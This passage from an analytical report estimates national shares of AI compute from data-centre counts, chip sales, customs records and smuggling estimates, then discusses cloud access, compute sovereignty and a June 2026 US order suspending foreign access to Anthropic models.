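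China's national share also falls when compute is measured in H100e instead of gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to put China at about 11.5% of world AI compute in gigawatts, but only about 5% in H100e. These figures imply that a gigawatt in China delivers about 40% as much computing power as a gigawatt elsewhere, which is also the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2. The close match is partly coincidence, because China also has many Nvidia chips and other countries still use much old hardware.

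Gigawatts are useful for planning power grids, and they work reasonably well for comparing Europe with the United States, since both use mostly the same hardware. H100e are better for judging a state's chances of training a frontier model, because a training run needs a certain number of operations. China can partly make up for inefficient chips by using more of them. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reported that Huawei's system used four times the power of its Nvidia rival, which is affordable where electricity is cheap. A total in H100e already includes these extra chips, while a total in gigawatts counts their inefficiency as extra capacity.

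Even within one country, sites can rank differently by power than by compute. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest in Epoch AI's database by power but third by compute, behind Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Estimates also depend on which power figure a source uses. The 96 sites in the database have 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other building loads.

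The result also depends on the numerical precision used to measure performance. The 75% and 15% shares in the 2025 dataset refer to 16-bit operations, so the recorded Chinese systems had about a fifth of the American performance. Measured in H100e, which takes faster 8-bit arithmetic into account, they had about an eighth. Presumably fewer of the Chinese systems had chips with fast 8-bit modes.

H100e can still overstate a country's capacity to train models and understate its capacity for inference, which means running finished models. Pilz and colleagues warn that Chinese chips may not reach their theoretical speed in training because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but its fast memory lets it perform about as well as the H100 on some inference tasks.

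### Planned sites counted as built

The largest errors in published rankings come from adding data centres that don't exist yet. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million H100e and China seventh, behind India, with 400,000. Its total for the top ten countries was almost 80 million H100e, although chip companies had sold only about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025.

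The ranking used Epoch AI's cluster data, which include planned sites as well as working ones. A few planned entries from the May 2025 version account for nearly all of the compute in several countries:

| Country | Total in the ranking (H100e) | Large planned entries (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 20 million (2030) and 2.5 million (2029) |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 5.1 million (2031), 1.5 million (2030) and 0.5 million (2028) |
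| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million (2028) |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million (2027) |

The 20 million figure is for a proposed 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI based it on the campus's stated power capacity and completion year, and called it "a very rough estimate". For sites several years away, Epoch AI assumes that chips will keep getting more efficient at the past rate, so the figure includes the performance of chips that nobody has designed yet. The 2.5 million figure is for a later phase of Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI on the same campus. Adding the two figures therefore probably counts some capacity twice, even if all of it is eventually built.

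Epoch AI marks these entries as planned and recommends a filtered version of its data, so a careful user can avoid the mistake. But totals based on announcements tend to favour governments that publicise ambitious projects over those that build quietly. Planned sites are relevant to a state's future chances if one allows for delays and cancellations and compares the sites with the threshold at the date they would open.

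### Scientific supercomputers

Counting machines that are poorly suited to AI also overestimates a state's AI compute. The Top500 ranks computers by how fast they solve systems of linear equations using 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and AI chips have special circuits that make these calculations much faster.

Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle are fairly close on the Top500 test, at 4.4 × 10^17 and 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second. But Fugaku has no GPUs or similar chips, and Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Some machines are hard to classify. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to include China's Sunway OceanLight, whose processors work mainly as general-purpose chips, but included it because the processors support 16-bit operations.

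The Top500 also misses most of the hardware that matters for AI. Companies owned about 80% of the performance in the 2025 dataset, up from 40% in 2019, and they have little reason to interrupt paid work to run the list's benchmark. The largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's first Colossus site. A government with a large national supercomputer may therefore still be very far from the frontier.

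The Top500 is a more reasonable guide to research output. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) found that countries with more supercomputing capacity also published more breakthrough papers combining AI and high-performance computing. This is only a correlation, and richer research systems probably have more of both. But many of the projects behind these papers need far less compute than a frontier model.

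### What secrecy hides

Chinese owners have become more careful about what they disclose. In the years up to 2021, the United States sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing centres and companies, often after they had announced new systems, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500. Chinese announcements often leave out the type of chip, combine several sites into one total, or give the number of server racks instead of chips. Owners who use smuggled chips have another reason to withhold details.

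Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit because Chinese sources have disappeared after American reports cited them. This may well keep the sources available, but it makes the Chinese data harder for others to check.

Based on a national estimate by the market research firm IDC, Pilz and colleagues think they found 10% to 20% of China's capacity. They think their American coverage was similar. The recorded American total was about five times the Chinese one in 16-bit performance, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10. It would be 2.5 if they found 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, and 10 if those shares were reversed.

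American companies are secretive too, and usually publicise only a few of their largest clusters. Satellite images help, but many data centres below 100 MW go undetected, and standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. For a middle power with only a handful of clusters, missing one site could easily halve the estimate.

A fleet large enough for frontier development would be much harder to miss. Even 700,000 H100e, the low end of the threshold for the end of 2025, would need about 600 MW of IT power with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, or about 1.5 GW with the chips at Horinger. A state could hide the fleet by spreading it over many smaller sites, but it would still have to obtain the chips and electricity without being noticed. Counting data centres is therefore better for ruling out a frontier-sized fleet at home in a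 middle power than for measuring exactly how much compute the state has.

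## Estimating national compute from chip imports and production

Researchers who count data centres miss the sites they cannot find. Another approach starts with supply. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, so one can estimate how many they have sold worldwide and then work out where the chips went:

national compute ≈ (chip imports − re-exports + domestic production) × computing power per chip

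National totals must add up to world supply, so if an analyst credits a chip to the wrong country, another country's total will be too low.

### How many chips the world has bought

Epoch AI estimates world sales separately for each chip designer, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the method. For Nvidia, Epoch takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it between chip models using comments from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The revenue method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is 8% too high, and 2.5 million Blackwell chips, which is 15% too low.

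Other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides that by a chip price estimated from manufacturing costs and profit margins. For Amazon, it starts from about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in two known data centres and assumes that these are roughly half of the total. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the median.

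The world total was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and probably over 40 million by July 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large data centres together had about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports slightly slower growth, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips delivered in the past twelve months make up about 70% of the stock. Epoch AI can therefore leave out chips from before 2022 and ignore the retirement of old ones without much effect on the total.

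### Following chips out of Taiwan

To make an accelerator, a factory has to mount one or more processors and several stacks of fast memory on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary of Epoch AI's work. Most of the world's AI chips therefore leave from Taiwan, where customs officers record the value and destination of each shipment.

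Taiwanese companies also make most of the servers that hold the chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Taiwan exports leapfrog China* names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as the main producers of AI servers, which contain eight accelerators each, or 72 in the largest systems.

For example, an analyst can estimate Malaysia's compute from the value of its GPU imports. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which relays Taiwanese government figures from a post on X, put these imports at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The $6.45 billion would buy around 180,000 H100e if spent on H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, or around 330,000 H100e if spent on Blackwell servers at about $50,000 per chip, since each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The analyst would then have to subtract any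 chips Malaysia re-exported.

Even the trade figures used as a starting point can be unreliable. TrendForce puts Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.40 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion for the same month. Both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration. The difference may come from revisions or slightly different product categories.

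### From dollars to computing power

The Malaysian range is wide because compute per dollar varies widely between chips. The table below uses prices from You and colleagues, which leave out most of the cost of the surrounding server.

| Chip | Approximate price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
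| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,000 |

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips amount to about 220,000 H100e, whereas dividing their value by the price of an H100 would give 720,000. For a shipment of Google's TPUs, the same method would give only about a fifth of the true figure, partly because Google pays Broadcom about 2.5 times the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers pay about four times.

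Analysts who estimate compute from trade values need some idea of who is importing the chips, because a country where American cloud companies install their own chips may have several times as much compute as its import bill alone would indicate.

### Where customs records mislead

No international customs code covers AI accelerators alone. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, by the trade-data company OEC, uses code 854231 for processors and controllers, which also covers the chips in laptops and washing machines. World imports under this code fell by 15% in 2023, to $304 billion. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware more than tripled over roughly the same period, from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion, but the import total does not reflect that growth.

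Wider trade categories are worse for estimating compute. World Trade Atlas' *The hardware behind AI does not have one center* counts exports of all integrated circuits and data-processing machines, which totaled $1.55 trillion in 2024, about fifteen times Nvidia's AI computing revenue that year. Its data also list Taiwan only under "Other Asia".

Some countries have their own, finer codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, used a language model to identify the ten-digit American codes that cover goods for building and running AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and their value had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for other imports. These codes capture the AI boom much better than code 854231 does, but they cover far more than accelerators.

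Chips also cross borders inside other products, and trade statistics count a chip inside an imported server or car as part of that server or car. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, calculates that the United States needs net imports of about 15% of the world's chips to meet its needs. Yet the country reports only 3% of world chip imports, or $40 billion.

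Server assembly also makes chips harder to trace. Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of American trade in AI-related products, and Mexico matters for both imports and exports, which suggests that American companies send components to Mexican factories and buy back the finished servers. Counting only a chip's first import would therefore credit Mexico with compute that is now in Texas, while adding up every border crossing would count the same chip two or three times. UN statistics double-count chips that pass through Hong Kong because they record the move to mainland China as another export.

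Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors and controllers in 2023, mostly because it re-exports so many. Chips can also get stuck there. In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. The H200 has the same peak computing power as the H100, so this is about 600,000 H100e, or more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. A tally that treated Hong Kong as part of China would include all of these chips, although none were in use.

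Ordinary installation delays can also make chip counts overstate a country's working compute. Epoch AI's sales data are meant to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, but buyers may need months to get them running. The error is largest for countries that are building fastest. If a country's stock quadruples every year and installation takes six months, only half of the chips it has received are running.

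### The national shares

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026 and updated in November, combines global customs records with estimates of domestic production. It is the source of the 72% American and roughly 10% Chinese shares of AI compute delivered since 2022. The Chinese share includes chips China makes itself.

何 also reports that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. These figures deserve somewhat less confidence than the 72% and the 10%, because they don't appear in Epoch AI's own summaries and 何 wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. They are still plausible. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect of a country that relies on Huawei's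 chips and weakened Nvidia models like the H20.

China's domestic production is among the less certain parts of the estimate. You et al. put Huawei's output at about 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure assumes about 800,000 chips, based mainly on a detailed estimate by SemiAnalysis. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, but You et al. suspect that this covers only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had been getting many of its processors from TSMC. Those processors could also be counted twice, once as an import from Taiwan and again as a finished Huawei chip.

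The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, and all other countries share the remaining 18%. That share comes to about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025. The leading developers each had roughly 700,000 to 900,000 H100e for research and development at the time, so 3.6 million would have been enough to match four or five of them. A middle power with a tenth of the 3.6 million would have had 360,000 H100e. Even if a single project could have used every chip in the country, it would have had only about half the low end of the leading developers' range.

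Published figures for individual middle powers are patchy. Malaysia's imports are the best documented because people suspected that many of the chips were being sent on to China. Murphy (2026) found in *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?* that Australia bought enough chips from Taiwan in early 2026 to noticeably alter its trade balance. The likely buyers were American cloud companies and regional data centre firms.

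Poor countries' AI chip imports are too small to stand out in trade data. A thousand H100s in servers would cost about $35 million, which could easily go unnoticed among a country's imports of ordinary computers. But broad customs codes can still set an upper limit. Suppose a country imported $100 million of computers and servers of all kinds in a year. Even if it had spent all of that on Blackwell servers at $50,000 per chip, it would have gained only about 5,000 H100e, less than 1% of what a frontier developer needed for research at the end of 2025.

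### Smuggled chips

If a company imports a chip into Malaysia and smuggles it to China, Malaysia's total will be too high and China's too low. The world total stays the same, because Nvidia reported the original sale.

Mismatches between two countries' trade records can point to smuggled chips. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smugglers hiding shipments from Malaysian customs but declaring them to Chinese customs. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, whereas selling such chips is legal inside China, so the importer has little reason to lie there.

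Mismatches like this can also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. But $3.2 billion is a large difference to explain this way, enough to buy roughly 90,000 to 160,000 H100e at the server prices used above.

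Customs records miss smuggled chips when the paperwork is false at both ends. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 server units declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes an October case in which servers bound for another Asian country were declared as electric components. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth only $13.4 million, about the price of one eight-chip server per shipment. Tracing individual shipments finds only a small part of what is smuggled.

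Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many chips smugglers have diverted. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appears to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch AI lowers the figure to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived. It then raises the result to account for undetected cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all diverted chips. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

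The other estimate starts with the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

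The true uncertainty may well be larger than this range suggests. The range's lower end is higher than that of either estimate because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, which makes extreme results rarer. That would be reasonable if the estimates had separate sources of error, but several cases appear in both. The detection rate is also largely a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

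Other researchers have reached similar totals, though not independently. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reused some of the think tank's assumptions about sellers. Some estimates count chips instead of H100e. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, which corresponds to about 466,000 chips, many of them Blackwells.

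*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer and higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. At 690 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt, depending on the age of the chips, that would be 1 million to 1.8 million H100e. The paper is from December 2026, so another year of smuggling could explain part of the difference.

China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, or 6% of the world total. Including smuggled chips raises its share to 9% in Epoch AI's median estimate, with a range of 7% to 14%. The explorer's 10% therefore probably includes many smuggled chips, which would appear in the customs data when Chinese importers declared them. Even at 14%, China would be far behind the United States, but smuggling could more than double its compute, which would matter a lot in judging whether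 a Chinese developer has enough for a frontier model.

### How the results compare with counts of data centres

The two methods agree fairly well about the leading countries:

| Estimate | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Data centres, later version (Visuals for Humans) | 77.6% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| Imports and production since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 18% |

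When compute is measured in H100e instead of 16-bit performance, China has about an eighth as much as the United States according to the data from Pilz and colleagues, and about a seventh according to the import data. Together, these similar results are better evidence than either alone because their likely errors differ. Chinese secrecy distorts a count of data centres, while broad customs codes and smuggling distort the import figures. The Federal Reserve (2026), which has examined both kinds of data, treats its count of Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

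Europe 2031 used ownership data that give China a lower share, about 5% in H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes how those data divide world sales among cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers. If the data omit most smuggled chips, that would explain much of the difference, because legal imports and domestic production alone come to about 6%.

The estimates differ more for the other countries, which have 18% of the world's compute according to import data but 10% to 12% in the data-centre counts. Smuggling can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up only 3% of the world's compute, and the 18% probably already excludes many of them. Some of the gap may come from small clusters, since smaller countries tend to have smaller data centres and Pilz and colleagues left out clusters below about 2,000 H100e in March 2025.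 Other chips may have been in transit or waiting for installation, and some countries have bought heavily since the data-centre counts.

For a middle power, known data centres give a rough minimum for installed compute, and recorded imports give something closer to a maximum. The two estimates can differ widely even for one company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

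## Cloud access and foreign control of hardware

Data-centre counts and import records assign a chip to the country where it is installed, but its users may be in another country. A developer in a country with no AI chips may be able to rent them from a data centre abroad, and a country can host many chips that foreign companies own and run for foreign customers. A state's usable compute can therefore be much higher or much lower than its installed compute.

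### Counting cloud regions

Public clouds sell computing time over the internet to anyone who pays. A cloud company divides its data centres into cloud regions, each a group of linked sites in one area, and customers choose the region where a job will run. The companies' websites list which types of chip are available in each region, so outsiders can fairly easily map where each type is offered.

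Lehdonvirta and colleagues did this in October 2023 for six companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They recorded whether each region offered any of five Nvidia chips, including the H100 and its predecessors, the A100 from 2020 and the V100 from 2017. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, had GPUs. They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

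| Category | Best chip on offer | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training | 17, including the United States, China, India, Japan and the UK |
| Compute South | V100, better suited to inference | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including nine with cloud regions but no GPUs |

Only the United States and the Netherlands had H100s. American export controls explain their absence from China, but not why most other countries had older chips too. The ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed suggested that distance matters much more for inference than for training. A voice assistant is annoying to use if its server is too far away, so cloud companies spread inference chips around the world. Training can happen almost anywhere, so companies concentrate their best chips in a few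 places, mostly in the United States, and foreign developers train their models there with little loss of performance. If this is right, many countries lack training chips partly because their developers can easily train abroad.

The main weakness of the census is that it counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, although the United States had several times as much AI compute according to the data-centre counts. Cloud companies keep their chip counts confidential, and none of the interviewees could or would provide them. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, and that some regions had so few that they could serve only a limited number of customers or train only fairly small models.

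Membership of the Compute North is therefore weak evidence about a country's chances at the frontier. Israel, Italy and Sweden each qualified with a single cloud region offering A100s. An A100 provides about a third of the compute of an H100, so it would take about 2.2 million A100s to match the 700,000 H100 equivalents at the low end of what a leading developer used for research at the end of 2025.

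The census also left out Google's TPU chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland was in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

### The OECD's version and the second census

The OECD has adopted the same method to help governments measure the AI compute in their countries. Its paper, *The geography of AI compute*, treats the 2023 census as a pilot and reports the results for OECD members. Thirteen had cloud compute suitable for training, four more had only inference chips, and the rest had none. The pilot found 101 cloud regions of all kinds in OECD countries, coincidentally the same as the number of regions with GPUs worldwide.

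The method is cheap, and anyone can check the results. The OECD plans to automate the data collection and add more chips and providers, but the websites still won't show how many chips each region has. The OECD also warns governments against treating a high count as a goal in itself, since some countries may be better off arranging access to compute abroad.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), repeated the census and added three European providers: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The results came out in 2025, but the data are from the end of 2024, according to the NZ Herald. The nine companies have about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they had 225 cloud regions, and 132 of these, in 33 countries, had AI accelerators. Twenty-four of these countries had hardware suited to training, and the other nine had only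 inference hardware.

Some press reports, including The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, give 32 countries instead of 33. They may have merged Hong Kong with mainland China, which the first census counted separately, but this is only a guess. The difference does not affect any state's prospects.

The number of countries with training hardware rose from 17 to 24 between the censuses, but this may overstate the spread of compute, because the second census covered more providers. The number of regions with accelerators fell from 27 to 22 in China. Argentina, Chile and Peru each lost the one region they had in 2023, which left Brazil as the only South American country with any. The cloud companies may have retired old V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

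Counting cloud regions also makes computing power look much more evenly distributed than it is. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions with accelerators, or 20%, and EU countries had 27, but the American share of computing power is above 70%.

### Who controls the chips on a country's soil

Hawkins and colleagues divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

1. how much AI compute is on the country's territory
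2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres
3. the nationality of the companies that supply the chips

A country can do well on one level and badly on another. Thirty-three countries had at least some AI compute on their territory, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had any run by a domestic company. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with accelerators, and since only 26 regions were in the United States, at least 61 of the 87 were abroad. On the third level, nearly every country depends on the United States, because most of the chips were Nvidia's. The second-level count probably understates the position of smaller countries a little, since the census left out local cloud companies.

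Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the second level in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, and identified the companies running them. American companies ran 18% of the projects by number but 48% by value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they ran 27% by number and 56% by value.

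The American share may well be higher than this. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for projects making up 36% of the total value, and American companies had three-quarters of the rest. The researchers also began their search by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects" in each country, which may have missed ordinary commercial sites run by American cloud companies. On the other hand, the data end in 2024, include projects that may never open, and measure investment, which is only a rough proxy for compute.

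The owner's nationality matters because governments claim authority over their companies abroad. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, lets American law enforcement demand data held by US companies wherever the data centre is. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that American chip licensing also depends on where the owner has its headquarters.

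*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) points out that having a company's headquarters or operations on its territory is not enough to give a government control. The host and home governments may both claim legal authority over the same data centre, and the outcome depends on how willing each is to enforce its claim and which one the company obeys.

A host government has power over foreign-owned chips on its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe territorial authority as the most enforceable kind, and suggest that a host could require audits of data and algorithms before a training run starts. But stopping a foreign company from training a model is much easier than getting its chips for a national project, because the company has usually promised them to other customers.

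A government could go further and seize the data centre. This might work once, if the staff stayed and the software kept running, but it would probably end the supply of new chips. The compute needed to reach the frontier rises about fourfold a year, so a seized fleet that matched a leading developer's would have a quarter of the necessary compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. Any state that loses its chip supplier faces the same problem, even if it owns all its hardware.

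Many governments have tried to gain more control by backing "sovereign AI" projects. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks companies own most of the projects. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. American companies also sell packages meant to give customers more control over their data and hardware. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, surveyed these packages and found that they increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence instead of ending it. For instance, a government might replace an American cloud with its own data centre full of Nvidia chips and software.

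### The case for counting rented compute

The best argument for counting rented compute is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent the vast majority of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. If owning hardware were necessary, neither company could have reached the frontier. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute.

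Renting also saves time, because a tenant can in principle start on machines that are already running instead of building a data centre while the threshold rises. The tenant doesn't need to find a site, a grid connection or engineers who know how to run a very large cluster.

Renting 700,000 H100s would cost about $12 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its training run. That is less than OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. Several middle powers could pay this, at least for a few years, although the bill would grow quickly if they tried to keep up with the leaders.

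The case for renting compute is very strong for smaller models. A country in the Compute Desert could rent enough chips for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's for several million dollars. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders and advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of domestic data centres case by case.

Leaving out rented compute can also distort comparisons between countries. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres outside China, and Epoch AI's ownership figures count those chips under the cloud company. If a Chinese developer rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips add to Malaysia's installed compute and to the developer's usable compute. An analyst who counts them as usable for both countries will overestimate how much compute the two could use at the same time.

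### Scarcity, contracts and consent

The main practical obstacle is finding enough chips. At the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million H100e were running worldwide, so a tenant looking for 700,000 would have needed 4% to 6% of them. Many were not for rent, because companies such as Google and Meta use a large part of their chips for their own models and products. Even a leading tenant can run short. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic originally planned to remove Claude Fable 5, its best generally available model, from its subscriptions because of concerns about compute capacity.

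Existing tenants have also reserved much of the capacity that companies have yet to build. Anthropic's commitments of more than half a trillion dollars, for example, include contracts lasting up to 20 years. To compete for this capacity, a state would probably have to make large commitments years in advance, before it knows how good its developers are. A long contract protects its holder from being outbid the following year, but a state arriving in 2027 would find that other customers already hold many of these contracts.

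States that want to rent compute also need its owners to agree. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% of compute located in the United States, but it measures ownership rather than location. The five companies have data centres abroad, and other companies own chips in the United States.

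Cloud companies may rent compute to a national project even if it competes with them. Google rents to Anthropic even though both develop frontier models, and SpaceX rents to both of them. But a cloud company might refuse a government because of security concerns, pressure from the US government or the prospect of a better long-term customer.

A state that wanted to avoid the five companies would have few alternatives. The remaining 29% of the world's compute came to about 5.8 million H100e. China's legal purchases and domestic production accounted for about 1.2 million of this, xAI for about 600,000, and CoreWeave for perhaps 600,000 to 1 million, based on its 850 megawatts of capacity. The other 3 million or so was spread over dozens of smaller cloud companies, private businesses and research laboratories, many of them also American. A state renting from this group would need more than a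 fifth of its combined compute.

Even a willing supplier may attach political conditions. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that an Emirati company agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. That deal was for buying chips, but a government that sets conditions on sales could also set them on rentals.

### The June 2026 access order

The clearest evidence that a government can withdraw remote access to AI comes from June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented.

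The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic argued that other available models could find the same software flaws.

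On June 26 the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1 with a new safety filter (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Foreign users had been without Fable 5 for just under three weeks.

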